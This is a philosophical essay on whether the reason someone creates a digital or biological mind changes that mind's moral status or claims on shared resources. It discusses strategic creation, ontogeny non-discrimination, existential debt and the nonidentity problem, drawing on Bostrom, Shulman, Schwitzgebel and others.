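# Whether a created mind's moral claims depend on why it was created

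## How creating a mind can be a way of claiming resources

A created mind is a digital or biological being that has welfare and exists because someone chose to make it. Most people think that a being with welfare has some claim on others, at least not to be harmed and often to a share of what they divide among themselves. A creator (whoever is responsible for the choice to bring the mind into existence) can exploit this by making beings whose claims other people feel bound to honour, then taking part of what those beings receive or relying on their votes. Strategic creation is the creation of a mind in order to gain from how others respond to its claims. The moral question is whether the creator's reason for making a being changes what everyone else owes it.

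Suppose a fund of 1,000 units is shared equally among all residents with welfare. There are 100 of them, so each gets 10 units. One resident then creates 100 minds at a cost of 2 units each, which doubles the number of claimants and reduces every share to 5. The new minds receive 500 units in total, and the creator, who owns the machines they run on, collects 60% of that in fees. The creator receives 300 units in fees, spends 200 creating the minds, and loses 5 from their own share, for a net gain of 95.

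| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The creator | 10 | 105 | +95 |
| The other 99 residents together | 990 | 495 | −495 |
| The 100 created minds together | none | 200 | +200 |

Making the minds used up the missing 200. The losers are the other incumbents, meaning those who shared the resources before the minds were created.

The fee represents any way the creator can share in what the new minds receive, such as rent, hosting charges or loyalty. The creator breaks even at a fee of 41% and gains only above that. The creator can also gain through voting, without any fee. If the residents run the fund by majority vote, the creator and 100 loyal minds hold 101 of the 200 votes and can rewrite the rule for sharing the fund.

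The residents could refuse to hand over any resources. Then the creator loses 200 units, and probably nobody tries the scheme again. But the 100 minds, who had no part in the scheme, also get nothing.

### Status, welfare and claims

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters morally to some degree for its own sake. A dog has moral status if there is some reason to spare it pain for its own sake, regardless of the effect on anyone else. Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one living it. A moral claim is what others owe a being, given its status, its interests and the situation. Two patients can have the same moral status but different claims on a hospital's insulin if only one of them is diabetic.

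So equal status does not by itself require equal shares, and much of the alarm about created minds comes from assuming that it does. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider a universal basic income that goes to humans and to a fast-growing population of digital minds with an equally strong claim to it. They argue that an equal stipend would have to fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the lower amount that a digital mind needs. An Arb Research commentary, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, replies that many countries pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people call that unfair discrimination. If humans need more to stay alive, a government can pay them more without giving them higher status.

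The reply that the fund should pay by need works up to a point. Suppose a fund of 1,000 units supports 100 residents, who each need 6 units to live, and 100 created minds, which each need 1. Equal shares of 5 would leave every resident short. Payment by need takes 700 units, so everyone survives and 300 are left over. But 400 created minds would use up the whole fund, and one more would put it in deficit. Payment by need delays the shortfall but doesn't prevent it, because people can still add claims on the fund by creating more minds.

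Unequal treatment can also favour the digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that officials who distributed income according to how much good it does would give most of it to digital minds, since the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a cheap digital mind alive for a year. Whether equal status favours existing people or the new minds depends on which further principle (equal shares, equal need, most benefit) people combine with it.

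In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) reach a similar separation from a different starting point. They ground the standing of persons in two capacities taken from John Rawls, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and argue that an AI system could have both without feeling anything. Such a system would be a person in the full political sense. But they tentatively reject simply giving artificial persons the same rights as humans on the same terms, because artificial persons would differ from humans in their identity over time, their conditions for continued existence and their reasons to cooperate. They leave open what the different terms would be.

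### Many minds or a few enormous ones

A creator can enlarge the claims on a fund either by making many ordinary minds or by making a few minds that each have a vast capacity for welfare.

The second, older idea comes from Robert Nozick. *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, describes imaginary beings called "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. If the monster always gains more than others lose, the theory seems to require everyone to sacrifice themselves to it.

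Shulman and Bostrom consider the term "utility monster" pejorative and use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They distinguish this from a "super-patient", a being with higher moral status than a human, whose pain would count for more than the same pain in a human. Whether anything could have such status is controversial, but a super-beneficiary doesn't need it. A mind on fast hardware might live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. A designer might leave out the boredom and satiation that limit human pleasure. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the designer could also give a mind wants that take almost no resources to satisfy, such as a wish that someone press a certain red button at least once, though many philosophers would deny that satisfying that wish adds to the mind's welfare.

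Shulman and Bostrom list ease of copying first among the routes to super-beneficiaries. The Arb Research commentary rightly points out that this confuses numbers with efficiency, since a large population of digital minds may have a large total claim even if each member turns resources into welfare no more efficiently than a human does.

Creating many minds and creating one enormous mind also exploit different rules. If the creator in the fund example spends the same 200 units on a single mind with 100 times an ordinary resident's capacity for welfare, equal shares make this a bad investment, because the new mind is one of 101 claimants and gets only 9.9 units. If the residents instead divide the fund in proportion to capacity for welfare, the new mind gets half of it, the creator takes 300 in fees, and the gain is again 95. Equal shares therefore protect the residents from enormous minds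 but not from numerous ones, while division by capacity leaves them exposed to both.

Schwitzgebel (2015), in *how robots and monsters might break*, gives an early example of a being that can divide into a million individuals, each claiming a vote and a share of public benefits, and perhaps merge again afterwards to enjoy what they collected. This being is a problem even for a system of individual rights, which seems to handle the utility monster because no amount of the monster's pleasure overrides anyone's rights. Equal rights presuppose that the holders can be counted and that their number is stable. Shulman and Bostrom similarly argue that the utility monster is not only a problem for utilitarians, since familiar commitments to equal transfer payments, political equality and reproductive freedom are enough to produce the conflict.

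In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell describes a variant of the utility monster that starts out in massive suffering, and suggests that intuitions may reverse in this case. It seems fine to most people to withhold resources from a being that would merely become more ecstatic, but not from one in agony. If that is right, a creator who wants concessions has a reason to make minds that are badly off, because others could not decently refuse to help them.

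### Why cheap copying changes the problem

Human parents have seldom been able to claim resources on any scale by having children, because pregnancy takes nine months, children are expensive to raise, and they can't vote for about eighteen years. A creator of software minds would face few of these limits. Given the hardware, the creator could quickly make exact copies of an adult mind.

In the example, the number of minds worth creating depends heavily on the cost of each one. At 2 units a mind, the creator does best by making about 72, for a gain of about 103 units. Past 195 minds the scheme loses money, because each new claimant dilutes the shares from which the creator takes fees. If the cost falls to 0.1 units while the residents and their principles stay the same, the most profitable number rises to about 668. The creator then gains about 446 units, and everybody's share of the fund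 drops to 1.3.

Schwitzgebel's *Strange Intelligence* (2026), a draft on AI persons who live very differently from humans, describes a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who creates a million duplicates in time to register for the November elections, or the day before a census. A waiting period before the duplicates can vote would only postpone the effect. A limit of one copy per person per year would still let the population double annually, a thousandfold increase in a decade. The duplicates would also apply for healthcare subsidies and unemployment benefits. Schwitzgebel concludes that society must "risk chaos or treat them worse than they seem to deserve." According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), if each AI instance had one vote, most political power would go to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

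The same logic applies to biological minds. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if humans could pour garden debris into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. They expect societies would restrict reproduction, perhaps by making parents post a bond, because otherwise a few people would bankrupt any welfare system.

The example assumes a fixed fund, but new minds might work and make everyone richer. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans might do more than 90% as well with 0.01% of the resources of a digital economy as with all of them, because the total would be so much larger. The Arb Research commentary fairly objects that they don't explain why; presumably they mean that extra wealth eventually stops helping a person much. But Shulman and Bostrom also describe how copying could continue until wages fell to the cost of running a machine, with natural resources as the limit. There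 would then be more wealth but also more minds with claims on it, so growth helps those already there only if something stops the number of claimants from growing as well.

It is uncertain how soon any of this could matter. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median estimate of the chance that such minds are possible in principle was 90%. The median estimates of the chance that they would arrive were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

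Assuming the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040, the median respondent expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a thousand humans within a year, a billion within five years and a trillion within ten. Respondents expected companies to produce most of them, but split on whether digital minds would be created deliberately or emerge as by-products of something else. Only deliberate creation can be strategic, though a company that discovers it has made minds by accident could then decide to make more for the payments.

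Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds likely or important. Other surveys offer a partial check. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, and *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports median estimates of a 25–30% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that in a survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, mainly about infant consciousness, 39% of respondents counted some future AI systems as conscious and 6% counted some current ones, though the survey had no "don't know" option. A fair number of informed people thus think the chance of digital minds is well above negligible, though this doesn't establish that such minds are coming.

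Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, suggests there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with computing power unlikely to be the limit. Shiller counts systems by observable traits such as stable goals and personality, so these are candidates for moral concern, and many may have no welfare. If demand sets the number instead, a payment for each mind would add to that demand.

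Survey respondents also doubted that super-beneficiaries would matter soon. Their median estimate was that minds with over 1,000 times the human capacity for welfare would account for 7.5% of digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind. Creating large numbers of ordinary minds is therefore the more immediate concern. One reason respondents gave was that nobody would have much commercial motive to build super-beneficiaries, but a rule that allocated resources by capacity for welfare would create that motive.

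### Three separate questions

A creator who passes off programs that aren't conscious as minds is committing fraud, and the remedy is to expose it. The hard case is the one where the creator is telling the truth, so suppose that the 100 minds in the example have welfare, and that the residents know how many minds there are and have measured their welfare correctly. This is a large assumption, because Caviola and Saad looked for a way to say where one digital mind ends and another begins, and gave up on finding a suitable one.

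Three questions then remain, and people often run them together.

One question is whether the creator acted wrongly in making the minds. The answer depends on the facts at the time: what the creator intended, what the neighbours stood to lose, and what lives the minds could expect. Moral theories can disagree even when they agree on these facts. Someone who thinks we have duties only to people who already exist will count 99 people made poorer and nothing to offset their loss. A utilitarian who values new happy lives might approve of the act while disliking the creator, if the welfare of 100 good lives outweighs what the neighbours lost.

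Whether it was right to create the minds doesn't automatically settle what others owe them once they exist. Shulman and Bostrom treat the prospect of creating super-beneficiaries separately from the case where they already exist, and note that the second case avoids the complications about merely possible people. They credit the philosopher Nicholas Agar with the argument that humans have reason not to create "posthumans" with greater moral status or potential for well-being, because such beings would have the stronger claim to scarce resources. This argument depends on the claims being good ones, since the reason not to create the beings would disappear if people could properly ignore their claims afterwards.

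Under equal shares, the neighbours bear most of the loss, 495 units, because nobody arranged anything else. They could try to shift it to the creator, through a charge or a bond, or to the new minds, by giving their claims less weight. The minds might have a full claim to 5 units each even if the neighbours are not the ones who should provide them, just as a hospital can work out what treatment a crash victim needs before anyone works out which driver pays.

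Suppose a resident makes the same 100 minds out of loneliness and charges them no fee. Each mind keeps its full share of 5 units, and the creator is now 205 units worse off, but the neighbours still lose 495. Anyone who thinks the neighbours may turn away the profiteer's minds has to say whether they may also turn away the lonely resident's.

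## The case that a creator's purpose does not change a being's moral status

The lonely resident's minds and the profiteer's minds could be copies of one program, differing only in why someone made them. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) propose a principle that covers this case, which they call ontogeny non-discrimination. Under this principle, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came to exist (their "ontogeny").

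Bostrom (2001) had put it more bluntly in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, saying that a being's origin does not affect its status and that deliberate design does not "undermine, reduce, or alter" it. Read literally, that is too strong. If a procedure during pregnancy causes a fetus to develop without a brain, the child's origin has affected its status. The later wording avoids this problem because it compares only beings with the same functioning and experience. A child who lacks a brain because of the procedure has the same status as one who lacks a brain through natural causes.

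Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue mostly from human cases. Here is the argument in steps, with a final one added to bring in the creator's purpose:

1. Some societies have ranked people by bloodline or caste. Most people now reject this and think that ancestry does not fix anyone's moral status.
2. Deliberate choice in making a child doesn't fix it either. Parents use family planning, in vitro fertilisation and gamete selection, and their children count as much as any others.
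3. Even a wrongful method of creation leaves the child's status alone. People who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby.
4. Where an origin does alter status, as with the child who has no brain, it does so by altering the mind.
5. The material a mind runs on has no more moral significance in itself than skin colour, so the same holds for artificial minds.
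6. Two minds with the same functioning and experience therefore have the same status, however they came to exist.
7. A creator's reason for making a mind is part of how that mind came to exist, so the reason doesn't change the mind's status.

The cloning example matters most here because it separates how we judge the maker from how we judge the child. Still, this is a generalisation from familiar cases, and a sceptic could object that they are not extreme enough, since nobody has used in vitro fertilisation to produce a voting bloc.

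Bostrom and Yudkowsky themselves warn against applying familiar norms to minds that reproduce quickly. In their example, an upload (a human mind transferred to a computer) copies itself until its clan can't pay for its electricity and depends on welfare. They conclude that reproductive freedom and the guarantee of every child's basic needs are "mid-level" norms, which suit a species that breeds slowly. Perhaps ontogeny non-discrimination is also a mid-level norm.

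Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on “Full” Moral Status*, describes a test by which a moral principle is basic for someone if no change in their factual beliefs would make them revise it. Unlimited reproductive freedom fails this test for most people, who would revise it if they imagined babies arriving every few minutes. Ontogeny non-discrimination, the principle that how a being came to exist does not in itself change its moral status, seems to pass. Learning that a mind took one second to copy, or has a million siblings, may change what anyone can do about its pain, but it's hard to see why it would make the pain matter less.

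### Finding a relevant difference

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, reach a similar conclusion without taking a position on what moral status is based on. Their no-relevant-difference argument has two premises. The first is that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. The second is that some possible AIs do not differ from human beings in any relevant respect. It follows that some possible AIs deserve about as much consideration as humans do.

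On this argument, anyone who wants to treat two beings differently must name a difference between them and explain why it is relevant. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in a later chapter titled *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, describe relevance as an adjustable parameter. A utilitarian might set it to the capacity for pleasure and pain, and a Kantian to the capacity for rational choice. They compare this to common arguments against racism, which rely on the observation that the races don't differ in whatever gives people moral status, without needing a theory of what that is.

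Because of this flexibility, someone who thinks a creator's purpose is a relevant difference can accept both premises and still give the profiteer's minds less moral weight. Schwitzgebel and Garza try to narrow the options by proposing that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. But their "social" properties include relationships that neither party knows about, and having been made as somebody's bargaining chip could be one of those. They consider an AI that is a blameless member of society and differs from its neighbours only socially, such as in who created it, and they think it would qualify for full status. That seems right, but it is a judgment about the case, and their definition of "social" doesn't guarantee it.

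Schwitzgebel and Garza also point out that a being's design history might be "unknowable to them or to anyone with whom they are likely to interact." Suppose that some members of a society began as infants built from raw materials, and that neither they nor their friends know this. Schwitzgebel and Garza think it would be a cruel mistake to lower these people's moral status if the truth came out. The same goes for purpose. Imagine that a mind has lived among the residents for twenty years, and everyone takes it for one of the lonely resident's companions. If somebody then finds a letter in which its maker explains a plan to collect fees, the discovery doesn't change the mind itself.

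A fact can be relevant even if no one can know it. If a man stole a painting, the theft still bears on who should have it now, even if his family has owned it for three generations without learning of the theft. But ownership of a painting is a claim against rivals, and people often settle such claims by looking at history. A being has no rivals over whether its pain counts for its own sake. So history could affect how much of the fund the new minds should get, since others also have claims to it, without affecting whether those minds matter.

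### Two identical minds

Suppose two minds run on neighbouring machines with the same program, memories and surroundings. A technician created one, Ash, by accident after leaving a test running over a weekend. A resident created the other, Birch, as a bargaining device to collect fees on its share of the fund. A fault now puts both in equal pain. The engineer on duty has time for one repair, which could spare Ash 6 units of pain or Birch 10.

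Anyone who counts Birch's pain at half weight must conclude that the engineer should help Ash, because Birch's 10 counts as only 5, which is less than Ash's 6. The engineer would then leave the greater pain in place because of a plan somebody made before Birch existed.

The two minds are identical, so Birch feels the pain just as much as the other does. Birch has also done nothing to deserve it. Danaher writes in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* that genetically enhanced babies "should not take a moral hit for the actions of their creators", and Birch is in the same position.

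Danaher considers the objection that being made for a purpose counts against giving robots moral status, which might also be raised against Birch. He replies that natural selection shaped humans for survival and reproduction without making them matter less. That comparison is a bit weak, since natural selection has no intentions. His comparison with religious belief is better, since people who believe that God made humans to serve and worship him do not conclude that humans have a lower status. Ownership doesn't help the objector either, because when some humans owned others, the ownership had to change.

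Danaher also answers an objection from Michael Hauskeller, who argues that if programming explains a robot's behaviour, that behaviour is not evidence of anything morally significant. A strategic creator would have a motive to program convincing cries of pain. But Hauskeller's objection concerns whether Birch suffers, and in this case the engineer knows that it does.

A more serious reason for treating Birch differently is that the resident may profit if Birch is helped. But if the resident had died last week and left no heirs, nobody would profit from the repair, and the reason would disappear even though Birch's history was the same. If the technician's employer found a way to charge fees on Ash's share, the same reason would count against helping Ash, whom nobody made for any purpose. The reason depends on who profits today, which may have nothing to do with why anyone made the mind.

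A similar point applies to deterrence. If engineers regularly left minds like Birch in pain, fewer people might create such minds. But the engineer would have just as much reason to leave Ash in pain if the public wrongly believed that Ash was the bargaining device.

Deterrence may still be a good reason, and it could conceivably outweigh Birch's pain, but it has to outweigh all of that pain. An engineer who thinks Birch's pain counts for half can neglect it on fairly weak grounds, while one who gives it full weight has to show that the deterrent would work, that the benefit is large enough, and that a less harmful measure, such as fining the resident, wouldn't suffice.

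### Relationships that raise status

Some theories of moral status consider more than a being's own characteristics. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest ontogeny non-discrimination as a principle to consider, but note that the theories of Mary Anne Warren and Shelly Kagan might require exceptions to such principles.

In *Moral Status* (1997), Warren combines several criteria. On this theory, moral agents have full and equal basic rights because of their own capacities. A being with more modest capacities can gain status from its relationships, so babies and pets have a higher status than their capacities alone would give them. Warnock, reviewing the book, thought this mixture fits how most people feel.

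If Ash and Birch are moral agents, they already have full status and relationships can't add to it. But suppose they have minds more like a dog's, and a family takes Ash in while everyone shuns Birch. Ash now has a higher status than its twin because of the family's kindness. The resident's purpose affected this only by putting people off, and Birch still has whatever status its own capacities support. A creator could also exploit this by placing new minds in households with children to raise their status.

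Warren's theory is weaker where it grants status on pragmatic grounds, because humans will flourish if they treat something as having it. Lovering objects that a racist could use the same reasoning to reserve full status for one race. The incumbents could use it too, since they would be better off if minds made for profit counted for less. Lovering suggests that Warren could fix this by giving a being's own properties strict priority, so that pragmatic considerations can never override the status those properties support. A bad purpose then couldn't lower Birch's status. If Warren's theory isn't changed in this way, perhaps the incumbents can lower it, but only with reasoning that would work equally well for the racist.

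### What a being could easily have been

Kagan's theory is a harder test because it can assign different status to identical minds. In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) introduced a view called modal personism, though he was not confident that anyone could adequately defend it. A "person" here is a being with capacities such as rationality and self-consciousness, and a "modal person" is a being who could have been a person. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, explains that in Kagan's later book, the more easily a being could have been a person, the more that possibility adds to its status. Someone who suffered severe brain damage in the womb could easily have been a person, so they have a higher status than a dog with similar abilities. The dog could have been a person only in a world very different from ours, with genetic therapies that nobody has invented.

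Suppose two artificial minds each have the capacities of a dog. Engineers meant the first to be a person, but a typing error spoiled the result. The designer of the second wanted a dog-like mind and got one. If modal personism applies to artificial minds, the first has the higher status, even if the two are now identical. So the makers' intentions can matter, because they affect what else the being could easily have been.

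What a being could have been can only raise its moral status, however. Lloyd quotes Kagan as holding that the possibilities that matter are those of higher capacities, and illustrates this with Romulus, a dog born by a genetic fluke with the mind of a typical human. Romulus could very easily have been an ordinary dog, but that does not lower his status. Likewise, a created mind keeps the status that its actual capacities support, even if its maker nearly chose a cheaper and less intelligent design.

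Those who already have moral status face the risk that creators will exploit the theory in the other direction, by making simple minds that would become persons if one setting were changed. Bostrom and Shulman suggest something similar about a being's potential, which also raises its status on some theories. An AI held back only by an arbitrary limit on its performance may have more potential, in the relevant sense, than one that would need far more computing power.

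There are good reasons to doubt that near misses matter this much. DeGrazia compares them to a field goal that a football kicker might have made but missed, which scores nothing. Lloyd thinks the best defence of Kagan's theory is that bad luck shouldn't be able to deprive someone of most of their status, but finds that the relevant kind of luck has little to do with near misses. Suppose two children are born poor, one to parents who lost a fortune on the stock market just before the birth and the other to a family that has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but that doesn't make their poverty a greater injustice.

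Lloyd also asks why good luck should be able to raise Romulus's status if bad luck can't lower anyone's. If Kagan gave up this asymmetry, minds that could easily have been duller would lose some status, so a being's origin could count against it. But this still wouldn't single out bad purposes. A lonely resident who nearly chose the cheaper design would lower the new minds' status as much as a profiteer who nearly chose it.

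### When a maker's intention fixes a being's end

Aristotelian theories of welfare seem to give the creator's purpose a more direct role. On these theories, a being flourishes by achieving its telos, the end that belongs to its nature. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind could have a telos in whatever sense humans have one, and that this telos might come from a creator's intentions or from the process that shaped the mind.

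If the creator's intentions determine a being's end, then Birch's end is to win resources for the resident, and Birch flourishes when the neighbours provide them. Refusing would then harm Birch in a way that it doesn't harm Ash, so the selfish purpose gives the neighbours one more reason to provide the resources, rather than weakening Birch's claims.

This theory is about what is good for Birch, not how much Birch's good counts. To get a lower status out of the telos, someone would have to add that beings made to serve other people's ends matter less. Schwitzgebel and Garza doubt that an Aristotelian has to give artificial minds a different telos from humans, and don't find the idea attractive unless some psychological or social difference comes with it. Ash and Birch do not differ psychologically. If Birch has never heard of the resident's plan and wouldn't care about it, it seems odd that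 the plan should determine what makes Birch's life go well. On this theory, the resident could have improved or ruined that life simply by having different thoughts on the day Birch was created.

### What equal status leaves open

There are reasons besides different needs to treat beings of equal status differently. Bostrom and Shulman point out that parents can have obligations to their own children that they don't have to other children, and that a government might have practical reasons to limit the political power of illegally copied minds, whatever their status.

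A mind's origin can still greatly affect who owes it what. Bostrom and Yudkowsky allow that creators may have special duties to the minds they make, which they wouldn't have to exactly similar minds made by someone else. Schwitzgebel and Garza go further. They reject the idea that a being owes its maker for its existence, and think that whoever deliberately makes a human-like mind takes on responsibility for its welfare, much as a parent does.

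Bostrom's early list of principles shows how these judgments can fit together. People ought not to create beings that they expect will harm the interests of those who already exist. Once such a being exists, it belongs to the moral community, its interests count, and its creator has a responsibility to make fair provision for it. Someone who accepts all of this can condemn the resident for making Birch, insist that the engineer take Birch's pain as seriously as Ash's, and require the resident to pay for the repair.

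They would still have to decide how much Birch should get from the fund, since equal status is compatible with dividing it equally, by need or by benefit. Equal status also doesn't settle who should pay when the creator can't. In the upload clan, the original has a duty to provide for its copies but, like them, has no money, so they will all stop running unless someone else pays for the electricity.

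## Whether being created on a condition limits what one can claim

A creator can accept that a mind has full moral status and still deny that it has any complaint. The mind exists only because the creator had a plan for it, and its life has been good overall, so the creator may think that carrying out the plan doesn't wrong it. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the objection from existential debt, a debt that a being supposedly owes its creator for existing and that weakens its claims.

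Their example is a robot with a human-like mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, the owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. The robot protests that it deserves to go on existing as much as the owner does. The owner calls it an ingrate and says it should be thankful for the time it has had.

People use a more familiar version of this argument to defend eating humanely raised meat. Suppose a steer grazes happily until the rancher kills it. They argue that the rancher would not have bred the steer for any other reason, so it could not have had the good life without the slaughter, and that the two together are good for the steer.

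*The Ethics of Procreation* (Kazez, 2010) retells a case devised by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. To pay for a $50,000 yacht, a couple agree to produce a child for a man who will keep him as a slave. They know they can't back out once they have signed. The master turns out to be fairly enlightened, and the child grows up with a life worth living and doesn't wish he had never been born.

The argument has four steps:

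1. The creator would not have made this being without expecting to treat it in a certain way.
2. The being's life is worth living, even with that treatment.
3. So making the being on those terms did it no harm.
4. So treating it that way later does it no wrong.

According to *What Is The Libertarian Theory of Parental Obligations?* (Desyllas, 2025), the economist Walter Block uses this argument to claim that abortion can't violate a fetus's rights, because a few months of life are better than none.

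### From creation to later treatment

Nozick tests the argument on people by imagining a society that limits how many children each couple may have. A couple who have reached the limit propose to have one more and to kill the child at three, or twenty-three, as a sacrifice or a meal. They point out that the child won't exist unless they are allowed to do this, and that some years of life are better than none.

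Nozick thinks this justification obviously fails. Once a person exists, not everything that leaves their life good overall is permissible, even for their creators. A creator is bound by a person's claims even if he made the person in order to violate them. Nozick extends the point to animals, whose claims may carry less weight. Breeding an animal only to do something that would violate one of its claims doesn't show that the animal lacks that claim.

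Schwitzgebel and Garza reply with an example closer to the robot case. Ana and Vijay have a son, who lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday they decide they would rather buy a boat than keep paying for him. They can't easily find anyone else to look after him, so they kill him painlessly. They argue that he has nothing to resent, because they wouldn't have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. Schwitzgebel and Garza find this odious. They allow that the boy in some sense owes his existence to his parents, but say that this is "not a callable debt."

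Step 4 does not follow from step 3. When Ana and Vijay were deciding whether to conceive, the alternatives for this boy were a short, happy life and no life. By his ninth birthday, he already exists, and his parents can either support him or kill him. Killing him would deprive him of perhaps seventy years of life. Step 3 compares his life with never existing, but whether his parents wrong him now depends on what else they could do now.

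Calling the parents' plan a "condition" of the boy's existence makes this easy to miss. He exists partly because they expected to be able to stop paying, but he never agreed to that as a term. He has already come to exist, whether or not they carry out the plan.

Desyllas calls this mistake a "moral offsetting fallacy", in which someone treats a benefit they have given as cancelling an obligation. In his example, a pilot takes you up in a plane, gives you a million dollars, and then parachutes out, leaving you in a plane you can't fly. The pilot can't claim that the money cancelled the obligation to you.

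A defender of the argument could fall back on a general rule that sometimes lets creators switch off what they have made, on the grounds that a complete ban would lead them to make fewer minds and many short, happy lives would go unlived. Nozick sees this possibility and says it would be worth working out the moral objections to such a system. One objection is that nobody suffers the loss of an unlived life, whereas Ana and Vijay's son loses most of his. Someone who thinks it good to add happy lives may still count the unlived ones as a loss. But they would then be saying that the boy should die so that other people will have more children, and that gives him little reason not to resent his death.

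The steer is a less clear case, and Schwitzgebel and Garza aren't sure what to say about it. Many people who accept humane slaughter think a painless death does a steer little harm, since it has no plans for the future. But that reason applies equally to a wild steer that nobody bred. If only the debt justified the killing, the rancher could kill the ranch steer but not an identical wild one, and I doubt many meat-eaters believe that.

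The profiteer in the fund example could use the same argument to defend the 60% fee. Each mind receives 5 units and hands over 3, and the profiteer wouldn't have made it without the fee. But the minds are now running, and the profiteer can either take the 3 units from each mind or let the mind keep them. Something else, such as the cost of electricity, might justify the fee, but the fact that the profiteer made the minds doesn't.

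The argument helps the neighbours even less, because if the minds owed a debt for existing, they would owe it to the profiteer, who could then charge more. For each additional tenth of the minds' shares charged, the profiteer would gain another 50 units.

### A contract the parents cannot undo

Kavka's couple are harder to criticise in this way, because they can't back out of the contract. The only things they do to the child are sign the contract, conceive him and hand him over. The master is more like Ana and Vijay. He could free the slave on any day, and the slave would still have existed, so the slave has an ordinary complaint against him.

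Whether the slave also has a complaint against his parents is an instance of the nonidentity problem, the puzzle of how an act can wrong someone who would not have existed without it and whose life is worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* presents it as a conflict between three intuitions:

- An act is wrong only if it makes things worse for someone who exists or will exist.
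- Giving someone a flawed but worthwhile life does not make things worse for them if they could never have existed without the flaw.
- Some acts of this kind, such as the couple's, are clearly wrong.

If the couple had refused the contract, they would have had no child or, almost certainly, a different one, because a child conceived at a different moment would have come from a different sperm and egg.

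Some philosophers give up the third intuition. David Boonin thinks the couple act permissibly. He suggests people condemn them because they confuse this case with ordinary ones, in which someone with a hard life has usually been deprived of a better one. David Heyd agrees that such acts aren't wrong, but thinks they fall outside ordinary moral assessment. Even if Boonin is right, he has shown only that the couple may have a child under the contract, not that the master may keep the child as a slave.

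Melinda Roberts denies that the child could have existed only as a slave. The couple could have refused the contract and still conceived at exactly the same moment. They were extremely unlikely to produce this particular child that way, but before they chose, they were just as unlikely to produce him under the contract.

Her argument is more convincing for software than for children. The profiteer could run the same program, with the same starting memories, and charge no fee. If that would be the same mind, then the fee makes it worse off than it could have been, and there is no puzzle about how the profiteer could wrong it. The profiteer might reply that without the fee, the mind would not have existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its account of Roberts, answers that if I shoot you in the arm, it is no defence that I would otherwise have shot you in the heart, because I could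 have done neither.

Other philosophers hold that an act can wrong someone without making them worse off. James Woodward gives the example of an airline that refuses, out of racism, to sell someone a ticket for a plane that crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saves the person's life but still violates their rights. Derek Parfit replied that someone who is glad to exist would waive any right that their creation violated. He compared this with a surgeon who amputates an unconscious patient's arm to save the patient's life.

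Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, argue that Parfit confuses consent with being glad afterwards. They imagine a plastic surgeon who anaesthetises a sleeping woman and improves her appearance without asking. She may end up better off, even in her own opinion, but the surgeon has still wronged her. Similarly, the fact that the slave child is glad to be alive shows that he is better off existing, but not that his parents respected his claims.

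That seems right about the surgeon, though the comparison isn't perfect, since the woman would still have existed if the surgeon had left her alone. An account based on rights also has trouble with a second couple, who are slaves with no means of escape, so any child they have will be a slave too. If the yacht-buyers act wrongly because they violate a child's right not to be born into slavery, then this couple acts wrongly too, which is hard to believe.

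### What a bad motive changes

The two couples' children may have equally hard lives, so the difference must lie in what the parents are doing. One proposal is that the yacht-buyers exploit their child, while the enslaved couple gain no unfair advantage from theirs. Kavka considered a principle, adapted from Immanuel Kant, that forbids treating either rational beings or their creation merely as a means. The profiteer would violate that principle when creating the minds, even if they later had good lives.

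Wasserman (2009), in *Harms to Future People and Procreative Intentions*, bases the created person's complaint on the creator's intentions. He argues that parents who want a particular kind of child, such as one with a genetic tie to them, don't wrong that child even if any such child will have a harder life than other children they could have had. They would wrong the child if they created it for purely selfish or other ulterior reasons.

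Wasserman supports this with two cases in which a policy brings people into existence and also kills them in midlife:

- In Parfit's "Risky Policy", a government chooses a dangerous way of storing nuclear waste. The resulting catastrophe kills people who wouldn't have existed under a safer policy. The policymakers had no intention of creating these people and were indifferent to their hardships.
- In the "Chauvinist Policy", humanity is becoming infertile, and American policymakers can use radiation to produce one last generation in either the United States or Russia. The Americans would die in midlife, while the Russians would live normal lifespans. The policymakers choose the United States because they want the last people to be American.

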